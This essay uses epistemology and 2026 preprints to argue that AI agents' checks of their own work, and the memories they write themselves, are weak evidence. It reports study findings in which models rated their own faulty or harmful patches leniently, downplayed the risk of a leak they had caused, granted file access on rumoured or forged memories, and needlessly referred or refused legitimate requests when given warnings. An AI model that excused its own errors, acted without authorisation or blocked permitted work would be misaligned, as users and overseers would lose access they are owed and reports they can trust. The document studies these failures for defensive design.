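He argues that, apart from a few odd cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification lets an inquiry support a claim if it could not have counted against that claim. In his example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he has none. The king learns nothing from the stories, even if they are all true. A developer who asks an agent to explain why its answer is right may be in the same position,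 if the agent can explain a wrong answer just as fluently.

Roxanne could have checked the tank with a dipstick. The dipstick could have shown a half-empty tank while the gauge read "full", so its agreement with the gauge would have been evidence that the tank was full.

### How far the circle matters

Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. Suppose a table looks red, and you conclude that it is red. If it is red, it isn't a white table under a red lamp, so you seem to have ruled out trick lighting without looking at the lamp. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* recounts that Cohen thought this reasoning was a poor answer to give his son.

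Cohen found the same problem in every theory that lets a source provide knowledge before anyone knows that the source is reliable. Requiring proof of reliability first would avoid the problem but could leave us with no knowledge at all. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, we can prove a source reliable only if we already know that some of its results are true. That knowledge must come from the same source or from another one, which then needs its own proof.

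Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, took a milder view. He imagined testing the track record of sense perception by collecting many beliefs based on it, checking each one and finding that, say, 97% are true. But to check whether there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, somebody has to look, or at least look at a photograph. This is not ordinary circular reasoning, because the premises don't include the conclusion that perception is reliable. Still, anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on perception in practice, which Alston called epistemic circularity.

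He concluded that such an argument can justify believing that perception is reliable, provided that perceptual beliefs can be justified without first proving it. But the argument cannot convince someone who truly doubts perception, because that person will also doubt the premises. And anyone who insists on an argument for every premise will soon have to use the conclusion as a premise.

In a later book, which the Encyclopedia quotes, Alston added that a crystal-ball gazer could use the same argument. If crystal balls were reliable, using one to check their track record would show it. The argument therefore does not separate trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones.

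That failure is decisive for anyone who must accept or reject an agent's work. The office agent's owner needs a verdict that tends to differ between good work and bad work, and she doesn't have to settle whether circular arguments can ever justify a belief.

Some philosophers think a complete ban on bootstrapping goes too far. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough to block the objection to reliabilism. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) also presents the other side of the puzzle, which is that it is unclear why nobody may use a legitimate method to certify itself.

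Alvin Goldman suggested, more usefully for agents, that we would notice if our eyesight failed at random, because it would give us many conflicting beliefs. A source can therefore reveal some of its own faults. However, eyesight that was systematically wrong could remain consistent, and we would go on trusting it.

### The argument in steps

The case against relying on an agent's own verdict runs as follows:

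1. A verdict is evidence that work is right only to the extent that it would probably have been different if the work were wrong.
2. An agent's work and its verdict on that work draw on the same beliefs and have the same blind spots.
3. So when a blind spot causes an error, the agent will probably miss the error when it checks.
4. A pass therefore says little about errors in the agent's blind spots.

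The first premise is Bayes' rule in words. The second is true of only some errors. Suppose the office agent has to list everyone who should lose access to the payroll folder. It wrongly believes that contractors stay on a project until their contracts end. Ruiz has left the project but has a contract until December, so the agent leaves Ruiz off the list. It then checks the list by looking up when each contract ends, and finds no mistakes. If it had instead skipped a line and left out somebody whose contract had ended, the same check would have caught the mistake.

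How much a pass is worth depends on the mix of these two kinds of error. Let $s$ be the share of the agent's errors that lie in its blind spots, where its check treats wrong work exactly like right work. Let $c$ be the chance that right work passes, and $d$ the chance that the check catches an error outside the blind spots. A pass then multiplies the odds that the work is right by

$$\frac{c}{s\,c+(1-s)(1-d)}$$

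Suppose $c$ and $d$ are both 0.9. With no blind spots, a pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 9. If 10% of errors lie in blind spots, the multiplier falls to 5, and if 30% do, it falls to about 2.6. If all of them do, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

More careful checking doesn't remove this limit. A check that caught every error outside the agent's blind spots would still multiply the odds by only $1/s$, which is about 3.3 when 30% of errors lie in blind spots. Repeating the check has the same limit. In this example, two passes multiply the odds by about 3.2, even if the second check has an independent chance of catching any slip that the first one missed. Two passes from checkers with unrelated blind spots would multiply them by about 7.

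### What ten agents' checks were worth

The argument doesn't show how large the blind spots are, so somebody has to measure how often agents pass their own wrong work. The preprint *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures this for ten terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. The agents attempted 89 tasks from the TerminalBench2.1 benchmark, such as repairing programs and completing mathematical proofs, three times each.

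The researchers compared each agent's check with the true quality of the work at that moment. Three language models read the record of each attempt and marked when the agent first had a complete solution, whether it then checked that solution, and what the check showed. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to the first complete solution on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official tests, which the agent had not seen. They got a valid result from 98% of the replays.

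Averaged over the ten agents, the main results were:

- The agents checked 99.53% of their complete solutions.
- Their checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong solutions.
- Of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks, 51.52% were right.
- The agents repaired 49.36% of the errors that their checks had correctly exposed.

A solution that passed was therefore only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. This is partly because the tasks were hard, with only 31.93% of first solutions right. The likelihood ratio separates the value of the check from the difficulty of the tasks. Right solutions passed 90.25% of the time, while wrong ones passed at most 38.57% of the time, since errors were found in the other 61.43%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.3, or 2.4 excluding the few checks that produced no usable result. These ratios are approximate because they use averages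 across models.

A pass therefore counted about as much as a "yes" from an adviser who is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. It raised the chance that a solution was right from about 32% to about 52%. On easier work that the agent got right 90% of the time, a pass from the same check would raise the chance from 90% to about 95%, so most of that confidence would come from the agent's record.

A reported error was much stronger evidence. The checks reported an error in 61.43% of wrong solutions and less than 10% of right ones, so a reported error multiplied the odds that the solution was wrong by about 6. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. An agent should therefore give more weight to a check that finds an error in its work than to one that finds none.

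The checks were useful for improving the work but were poor evidence that it was correct. Average accuracy rose from 31.93% at the first complete solution to 57.34% at the end of the attempt. Agents repaired between 23.65% and 75.68% of exposed errors, and those that repaired a larger share also had higher final accuracy. This correlation does not show how much better repair alone would help, because repairs add directly to final accuracy and a more capable model is likely to do better on both measures.

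The differences between models are more surprising. The table shows five of the ten models, and its last column is calculated by dividing pass rates in the same way.

| Model | First solutions right | Errors exposed by own checks | Passed solutions right | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 2.5 |
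| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 2.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 1.8 |

The four agents with the highest final accuracy exposed between 49% and 58% of their own errors, while the other six exposed between 63% and 72%. GPT-5.5's check of its own work added less than Qwen3.5-9B's did, and a pass from GPT-5.5 deserved more confidence only because GPT-5.5 was more often right to begin with.

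A likely reason is that a better agent avoids the easy errors while it works. Suppose a weak agent makes ten errors, three of them in its blind spots. A better agent with the same blind spots avoids six of the other seven, so three of its four remaining errors are in blind spots. When the better agent passes its own work, that raises the odds that the work is correct by a factor of at most 1.3, compared with 3.3 for the weak agent. If this explanation is right, more capable agents will not automatically become better judges of their own work.

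The measurements could overstate or understate how reliable an agent's verdict is. The language models that labelled the attempts made mistakes. On 20 attempts whose labels the researchers had reviewed by hand, the models got all the labels right between 77% and 87% of the time. An error counted as exposed if it was visible in the output of a check, even when the agent didn't notice it at first, so the agents' verdicts may have been worse than these figures suggest. But very narrow checks also counted, such as confirming that a file exists, so an agent that tested its work thoroughly might do better. All ten agents ran on the same software, which included no instruction to check anything.

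The study also does not show why the agents missed errors. Some probably relied on the same false belief in the work and the check, as the second premise predicts, while others may have run too few tests. In the formula above, a blind-spot share of about 35% would produce the measured multiplier if the check caught 90% of other errors, but so would a check with no blind spots that caught only 61% of errors.

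### The same work in a new conversation

Another preprint found a weakness that has nothing to do with missing knowledge. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten language models to rate actions and pieces of code, and varied where the work appeared in the conversation:

- In the baseline, a user showed the model the work in a new conversation, without saying who had produced it.
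- In the same-turn version, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply.
- In the previous-turn version, the work appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

In one setting, the models wrote patches, which are small program changes meant to fix a reported fault. The researchers ran the project's tests to find out which patches worked. They then used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

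When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated sound patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as an earlier reply, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. If each sound patch is paired with each faulty one, the ratings put about 1 in 100 pairs in the wrong order at 0.99 and about 11 in 100 at 0.89. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for faulty patches.

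The wording of the request can't explain the drop. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, presented as its own work in the same two formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was strongest when a model judged work it had actually produced.

Telling a model who had written the work made little difference to its ratings. The researchers described insecure patches as the model's own, as another model's or as nobody's, and each model's average ratings usually varied by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The position of the work in the conversation mattered far more than a statement about its author, although displayed names had a large effect when agents chose between websites or subagents.

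The effect on decisions can be large. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch in which they had followed harmful instructions planted in the code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just disclosed them itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not reliably reduce the bias.

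Khullar and colleagues note that their experiments were simple and did not cover long tasks with many steps. Not every model showed the bias in every setting. The AUROC figures come only from the patches, because the other settings had no tests to establish the true answer.

### From self-correction to training

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback. The revised answers were often no better and sometimes worse. The researchers also pointed out that some earlier reports of success had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which no agent could do in ordinary use.

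Those early results come from models that are now several generations old, so they don't show what current agents can do. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tsui and colleagues, who found that models corrected errors that came from outside but not identical errors in their own output. That suggests the models often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it to their own work.

Luo and colleagues tried to correct this failure through training. They let a small model work until it had a complete solution, then handed the task to a stronger model, GLM-5.2, which checked and repaired it. They kept only the attempts that passed the official tests and trained the small model to imitate the stronger model's part. The table compares the share of TerminalBench2.1 tasks solved with this method and with the usual one, in which the small model imitates the stronger model from start to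 finish.

| Small model | Before training | Imitating whole solutions | Imitating checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |

The trained models corrected more wrong first solutions, and their first solutions also improved. In a separate comparison, Qwen3.5-9B solved 33.3% of tasks after training on repairs to its own attempts, but 29.2% after training on repairs to GLM-5.2's attempts. Training on its own mistakes probably taught it more about the mistakes it was likely to make.

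An agent can therefore learn to check its own work. But the training used the official tests to decide which repairs were good enough to imitate. If the small model had chosen the examples using its own judgment, it would have learned from every faulty repair that it mistook for a good one.

### Objections

Code gives an agent access to facts outside itself. Luo and colleagues describe an attempt in which GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that $n+m=m+n$. Its first proof was wrong, and the compiler, a program that tests each step of the proof, rejected it and identified the faulty line. The agent corrected the line, and the compiler accepted the result. The compiler's check did not depend on the agent's beliefs about the proof, so it provided independent evidence that the proof was correct.

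That is a good reason to let agents run programs, but the figures above already include that benefit. The judges counted a check only if the agent had obtained outside evidence, for example by running a test or inspecting a file. A statement that the work "looks correct" did not count. Even with this evidence, a pass multiplied the odds by only 2.3 or 2.4.

An agent's verdict on its own work is weak evidence because the agent chooses what to test. For example, one agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start. The script misread any database address that contained a port number, and the agent found the bug because it happened to try one. If it had not thought of port numbers, it would probably have tested a simpler address, and the script would have passed.

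A second objection is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 391 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 17 × 23 works. On a problem like this, an agent's check could be almost perfect even if its first attempts were usually wrong. The proof of $n+m=m+n$ is similar, because the compiler can test a proof that the agent struggled to write.

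An agent's verdict on its own work can be stronger evidence when the answer is easy to check, but only about what the check tests. A compiler can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the user wanted that statement. Many office questions have no easy check. For example, to confirm that Ruiz has left the project, the agent has to find out whether Ruiz has left, which was the original task.

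The case for fresh context is harder to dismiss. In a new conversation, GPT-5 separated its own good patches from its bad ones as well as Claude Sonnet 4 did. An agent that judged its own work about as well as an independent checker would count against the thesis, and this result comes close. It shows that blind spots do not always ruin a model's judgement of its own work. Developers should use this remedy, since starting a new conversation is simple and takes only some extra computation.

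Still, the result comes from one model in one setting, and an AUROC describes only how ratings are ordered. A model could rank every working patch above every faulty one and still give the faulty ones 8 out of 10. To know whether 8 means "accept" or "reject", a developer must compare the ratings with test results. Calculating GPT-5's AUROC of 0.99 from its ratings also required those test results.

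The deepest objection is that everyone has to start from some unverified faculty. We cannot check our eyesight, memory and reasoning without using at least one of them. The Encyclopedia describes Wittgenstein's comparison with a door, which can turn only if its hinges stay put. If people may trust their own faculties without proof, demanding proof from an agent seems unfair.

Alston's definition of a basic source helps to answer this objection. A source is basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use beliefs from that same source. Sense perception as a whole may be basic, because we have no other way to find out about physical objects. An agent's verdict on its code is not basic, because somebody else can run the tests. The office agent's opinion about Ruiz is not basic either, because somebody can ask the payroll manager. Somebody must eventually trust something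 without proof, as the objection shows, but that is no reason to choose the agent's verdict when an independent test is available.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought we must accept the reliability of our faculties as a first principle. He also thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

### When a self-check counts

An agent's verdict on its own work can count as evidence once someone has independently measured the error rates of such verdicts, but the verdict cannot be used to establish those rates.

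Suppose the company independently checks the outcomes of 200 of the office agent's past tasks, of which 100 were right and 100 were wrong. The agent's own check passed 90 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a task is right by 90/40, or 2.25. If the agent normally gets 80% of such tasks right, a pass raises the chance that this one is right to 90%. That may be enough for a draft email, but not for a change to the payroll folder's permissions.

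Now suppose a second agent's check passed 90 right tasks and only 5 wrong ones. A pass from this check multiplies the odds that the work is right by 18, which raises the same 80% to nearly 99%. The company could reasonably accept this agent's routine work based on its own check. The thesis allows that some self-checks are strong evidence.

If the company had used each agent's own verdicts as the outcomes, every pass would have counted as correct. Both agents would have appeared to make no false passes, so the company could not have told the agent with 40 false passes from the agent with 5.

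The measurement also has to match the way the agent will work. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers often test a model's judgement on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere. Such a test would have given an AUROC of 0.99 when the model rated another model's patches, but the same format gave 0.89 when it rated its own. The company should therefore test the office agent's judgement on tasks it completed itself, shown in the format it will use at work.

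As with any track record, it should keep separate error rates for each kind of task and remeasure them when the operator changes the model or the checking prompt.

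## What happens when an agent writes and rates its own memories

The office agent's note "Ruiz cleared for payroll" does not show where it came from. Asking the agent whether the note looks sound means asking it to grade its own output, and models tend to be lenient when they do this. The agent can also save today's conclusion as a note and read it as evidence next month.

### One turn of the loop

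The note about Ruiz could have arisen like this:

1. The agent reads a claim. In a project chat, a contractor from another firm writes that Ruiz will probably get payroll access soon.
2. The agent rewrites the claim as a note. In this step, consolidation, the remark becomes "Ruiz cleared for payroll." The speaker, the word "probably" and the future tense are gone.
3. The agent retrieves the note. A month later Ruiz asks for the folder, and a search of the memory store returns the note. It looks the same as a note of something the payroll manager decided.
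4. The agent acts, and enters Ruiz in the access register.
5. The agent stores the result: "Gave Ruiz payroll access, as previously cleared."

The next time Ruiz's access comes up, the agent finds two notes that agree. The second shows only that the agent once opened the folder, which the payroll manager never approved, but it looks stronger than the first because it records something that really happened. Even if nobody lied, treating this log entry as permission would be authorisation laundering, because a stranger's guess would become grounds for access just by passing through the agent's records.

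The loop can also lead the agent to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the contractor is right about such things 60% of the time, so the remark has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the agent first thought there was a 20% chance that Ruiz had clearance, the remark should raise that to 27%. If the agent later finds five notes that all come from that remark and treats them as independent, it will multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and arrive at 65%, even though nobody has told it anything new.

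### Confident wording

*Manufactured Confidence* tests what an agent does once it has a false memory. In the main experiment, the agent controls access to files with four levels of clearance: viewer, editor, administrator and owner. It must grant each request, deny it or refer it to a person. Five models received the false memory that Alice, a viewer, is an administrator, in seven different wordings. The table shows the share of requests that each model wrongly granted.

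| Wording of the memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Forged official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
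| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests. After a confident claim, the models granted requests allowed to administrators but not to viewers, and refused only those reserved for owners. The models responded mostly to how certain the claim sounded. Naming an ordinary user as the source made a clear difference only for Haiku, and a forged official source worked no better than a plain statement.

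When Alice really was an administrator but the agent had a confident memory that she was only a viewer, all three models tested refused every legitimate request, so they were not simply inclined to say yes. When the memory included the word "probably", Sonnet and Llama referred the requests to a person, while GPT-4o-mini still refused them all.

Results were similar but less clear-cut for an agent that approves spending. Its memory overstated the budget, and it wrongly approved 38% of requests whichever confident wording the memory used, again with all five models. Using "probably" reduced this to 5% with Haiku but only to 33% with Sonnet, and made no difference with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen.

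Some expressions of doubt had little effect even on access requests. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like a plain statement. When explaining why they granted these requests, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt, while Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases. GPT-5.4, a newer model, wrongly granted 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, compared with 27% to 54% for the original five models. The problem may shrink as models improve, although the smaller GPT-5.4-mini still granted 41%.

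### What memory products remove

An experiment tested where the confident wording comes from by sending casual messages about Alice's promotion to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. Both use a language model to turn conversation into short facts. A third store, the control, kept each message word for word.

Both products rewrote all five versions of the message as statements of fact and left out the speaker. One passing remark in small talk about a coffee machine became a statement that Alice had been promoted around 19 June 2026. The control always kept the original message and its speaker. With mem0's notes, all five models wrongly granted 72% of requests. With the control, Sonnet granted none but the other four still granted 72%, so keeping the exact words helped only Sonnet.

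This experiment is weaker evidence about lost doubt than the paper suggests. All five messages stated the promotion as a fact, though in a casual tone, so there was no "probably" for the products to remove. A smaller test on Zep, a product that stores facts as a network of linked records, shows that consolidation can keep some kinds of doubt and lose others. Zep did not turn "probably an admin" into a plain fact for any of 12 people, but it did so for 11 of 12 rumours and for all 12 claims that came with a named source.

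The wording of the instructions also matters. When the model that writes the notes was told to keep any doubt or attribution in the original message, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and notes of statements that were rightly confident stayed usable. This improvement is easy to make, but it can't stop an attacker who writes a confident lie.

Honest statements can cause the same failure when they go out of date. In another test, Alice really had been promoted but later lost the role. When the agent's conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their notes, and the agent made no wrong grants in 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the products kept the old promotion as current, and Sonnet wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. No wording of the note could have prevented this, because the promotion was certain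 when the agent heard about it. The agent needed either an expiry date on the note or to check Alice's clearance again.

### Warnings and a second source

An obvious response is to attach a warning to every note, and the paper tests two kinds. A passive tag described the memory as unverified, while an active instruction told the agent not to trust it and to refer any decision that depended on it. The paper also tests both warnings on correct memories to measure the harm they do. The table gives the results for the passive tag.

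| Model | False memory, no tag: wrong grants | False memory, tagged: wrong grants | Correct memory, tagged: needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The tag did little or nothing for three models. It helped the other two, but also made them refer many requests they could have decided correctly. The active instruction eliminated wrong grants with every model, but every model then referred every request, including those based on correct memories.

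Neither warning helped the agent tell true notes from false ones, because both kinds carried the same warning. A warning can make an agent more cautious in general, which is useful when a mistake would have serious consequences, but a person then has to do the agent's work.

Adding a second source worked much better. Three of the models received a directory of employees' clearances along with the false memory, and all three decided every request correctly and referred none. They also did so without the instruction to distrust the memory, so the improvement came from the directory.

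However, the directory was always right, and the agent's instructions described it as authoritative. The test shows that these models will use a good source when told which one it is, but it leaves open whether they could choose between two sources of unknown quality.

All these experiments used small sets of invented cases. The test of stale facts, for example, used four conversations per condition for each product. The author set the models to give nearly the same answer each time, so the percentages describe these cases exactly but don't show how often such failures happen in real offices.

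### How a store drifts

One bad note does limited harm if the agent soon writes better ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, a preprint by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), tested whether this happens by having agents read from and write to the same store 150 times. In the main experiments, each store began with ten records about one invented fact, such as a figure for a made-up company. The false records gave a value with one wrong digit. At each step, the agent retrieved eight records at random, answered a question about the fact and added its answer to the store. The store was append-only, so nothing was ever deleted.

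The researchers describe the loop with a few symbols:

- $n$ is the number of records in the store, and $f$ is the share of them that are false.
- $k$ is the number of records the agent retrieves, which was eight.
- $\varphi$ is the share of the retrieved records that are false.
- $\gamma(\varphi)$, the copy function, is the chance that the agent writes a false record after reading that mixture.
- $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$ is the average of $\gamma(\varphi)$ over all the mixtures the agent might retrieve from the store.

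A store with $n$ records contains $nf$ false ones. After a false answer it has $nf+1$ false records out of $n+1$, and after a true answer it has $nf$ out of $n+1$. Averaging the two by their chances gives the expected change in the false share:

$$E[\Delta f]=\frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)-f}{n+1}$$

The store therefore tends to get worse when the agent's answers are false more often than the records already in the store.

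If a store holds nine false records and one true one, eight records drawn at random include the true one 80% of the time. Gemma 3 27B, one of the models tested, copied the false value 93% of the time when seven of the eight records were false, and every time when all eight were. So $\gamma_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1.00, or 0.944. One new record is therefore expected to raise the false share by (0.944 − 0.9)/11, or 0.004, from 90.0% to 90.4%.

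That small average combines two very different steps. If Gemma repeats the falsehood, the share rises to 10/11, or 91%. If it writes the truth, the share falls to 9/11, or 82%, and the next retrieval is likely to contain more true records. Gemma's copying rate also falls steeply as the mixture improves, from 93% with seven false records to 10% with six and at most 5% with five or fewer. A store that gets slightly cleaner is therefore much more likely to keep getting cleaner.

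Two of Gemma's runs show how much the first step can matter. In both, the agent began by retrieving seven false records and one true one. The store ended 7% false in the run where the agent then answered correctly, and 99% false in the run where it repeated the falsehood.

Across five models, 220 runs began with a memory store that was 90% false. Of these stores, 173 ended more than half false, 39 ended less than a third false, and only eight ended in between. The average final share of false memories was 79%, but few stores ended near it. More capable models also ended with mostly false stores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20.

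### The one-in-eight threshold

The same formula shows when a rare falsehood will spread. Suppose a store of $n$ records contains exactly one false one, so $f=1/n$. The agent retrieves that record with probability $k/n$. Let $\gamma_1$ be the chance that it then copies the falsehood, and assume it never invents the falsehood when all the retrieved records are true. Then $\gamma_{\text{eff}}$ is $\gamma_1 k/n$, which is greater than $f$ when

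$$\gamma_1>\frac1k$$

The agent retrieves eight records for each one it writes, so a false record gets eight chances to be read, and the threshold is one in eight, or 12.5%. To keep the false record from spreading, the agent must resist it at least seven times out of eight.

Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on 36 real facts, all capitals of places listed in the database Wikidata. For each fact, they used another real capital as the falsehood. The threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs.

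That is less impressive than it sounds. The stores began only 10% false, and the published results imply that just 19 ended mostly false. A rule that always predicted a fall in the false share would have been right in as many as 341 runs. The researchers also measured the copying rate in the same runs whose direction they used it to predict, so the result partly describes what had already happened. To forecast with the threshold, a developer would have to measure the copying rate first and then predict new runs.

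A store that starts mostly true can also become mostly false. When Gemma started with one false record in ten about an invented fact, 10 of 20 stores ended mostly false. Yet in the runs that began 90% false, Gemma copied a false record only 3% of the time on average when it was the only false one in view. Those runs reached that point only after the store had mostly recovered, so the 3% probably leaves out the facts on which Gemma copies most readily.

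A model's own knowledge gives it some protection against false records. When all eight records agreed on a false capital, the models repeated it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. They had no knowledge of the invented facts and repeated the falsehood every time. The office agent's situation is closer to that of the invented facts, because a model wouldn't have learned in training whether Ruiz is still on the payroll project.

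### Four ways to intervene

One defence is to store a new record only if it agrees with the records already there. Chen and colleagues tested a simple version of this check, which accepted the agent's answer only when it matched the majority of the retrieved records. The check helped all five models when the store started mostly true, and harmed all five when it started mostly false. If nine of a store's ten records are false, any eight retrieved will include at least seven false ones, so the check rejects every true answer and accepts every repetition of the falsehood. In a further test with three models, the stores ended between 73% and 93% false without the check, and 99% false with it.

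When an agent wrote most of the store itself, agreement with the store is therefore no evidence of truth. The test does not cover more elaborate gates, and Chen and colleagues point out that existing products also consider factors such as how recent or useful a note is.

Marking each record with its origin also failed as a general remedy, since it made mostly false stores cleaner with only two of the five models. The marks cut one model's copying rate from 80% to 22% but raised another's from 31% to 58%. The researchers then varied how well the marks matched the truth. With all five models, stores ended cleanest when true records tended to carry the better mark, less clean when the marks were scrambled, and least clean when the marks were misleading. Marks of intermediate quality did not follow this pattern, so slightly more accurate marks do not always produce a slightly cleaner store.

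An accurate mark that reads "written by the agent" can't help anyone separate true records from false ones if the agent's own records are wrong as often as the others. The mark becomes useful once somebody has checked outcomes and found that one origin is more reliable than another.

Corrections also worked better when they came early. Chen and colleagues added 15 true records to each run of 150 steps, either at the start, at regular intervals or at the end. Without corrections, 47% of the memory stores ended mostly false. That share was 40% with late corrections, 33% with evenly spaced ones and 20% with early ones. With 45 true records, early correction reduced the share to 7%, while late correction left it at 47%.

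Part of the reason is dilution. If nine of a store's ten records are false, adding 15 true ones lowers the false share to 9/25, or 36%. If the store has grown to 145 records and is still 90% false, the same 15 corrections lower it only to about 82%. Early corrections also change what the agent reads for the rest of the run, and so what it writes. These percentages come from only 15 runs each, but early correction still did best and late correction worst when the researchers repeated the comparison with 220 runs per schedule.

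An office is likely to achieve more by checking the first notes about a new person or project, before the agent has built on them, than by making the same number of checks a year later. It can do this even when it can't yet tell which notes are wrong.

All these results depend on how the agent retrieves its notes. Real memory products usually rank notes by their similarity to the question instead of drawing them at random. When Chen and colleagues switched to this ranking, the share of stores that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% among those that started 10% false, and rose from 93% to 100% among those that started 90% false. In an earlier check, ranking had returned the same eight records at every step, so new notes never influenced the agent.

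Ranking therefore preserved the store's quality, whether good or bad. It couldn't favour true records because the question didn't contain the answer, so true and false records resembled it almost equally. The comparison was small, and one explanation the researchers proposed, based on how much the retrieved evidence varies from step to step, failed a follow-up test. Developers should therefore measure drift with the retrieval method their agent will use. Stores that delete or overwrite notes may also behave differently, since true records always remain available in an append-only store.

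### Authority lost in consolidation

A true note can also lead to an action that nobody authorised. The preprint *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse. It occurs when consolidation keeps a claim but loses information about what the claim's source was entitled to authorise.

The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, such as where the user lives, and lead to the same later task, such as updating the user's profile. In one conversation, the user states the claim directly, so the agent may act on it. In the other, the claim comes from elsewhere, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it, so the agent should not act on it.

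The researchers combined seven ways of writing notes, most of them adapted from existing memory products, with each of seven language models. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, mem0's older instructions with GPT-5.5, avoided it by storing none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, stored 8.2% with their limits intact and stored 17.8% as if they had more authority than their source. About two-thirds of the stored claims had therefore gained authority.

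Better instructions reduced the problem. When the instructions required the models to store the claim but gave no guidance about its source, 55.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority. The figure fell to 9.9% when the instructions also required the models to record the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim. The models kept nearly the same share of claims in both tests. Another language model judged these notes, so the exact rates depend partly on its judgement.

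Zhan and colleagues then gave ready-made notes to agents built on the same seven models and counted their actions. They scored each action by whether the agent called exactly the right tool with the right details, and did not use a language model as a judge.

| What the agent received | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with a general warning | 26.2% | 26.1% |
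| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the note contained only the claim, the agents acted about equally often with or without authority, because nothing in the note distinguished the two cases. The general warning halved both rates, much like the warnings in *Manufactured Confidence*. Describing the source in words helped only a little. A separate label helped much more without reducing useful work, probably because it specified what the agent could do with the claim, so the agent didn't have to infer this from the source.

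In a test of the whole loop, a language model identified which message had supplied each note, and a fixed rule then labelled the note by the speaker's role. A user's statement could authorise an action, but an assistant's statement or a tool's output could not do so alone. Without labels, the agent took 59 unauthorised actions in 350 cases. With the predicted labels, it took none and completed 140 authorised tasks, up from 139.

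This is a strong result for one combination of models, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. Only 70 of the 350 cases were fully held out from the choice of models, and zero failures in 70 cases is consistent with a true failure rate of about 4%. About 0.6% of the predicted labels gave a note too much authority, though none of these errors led to an unauthorised action in the test.

### Origin-bound authority and lineage

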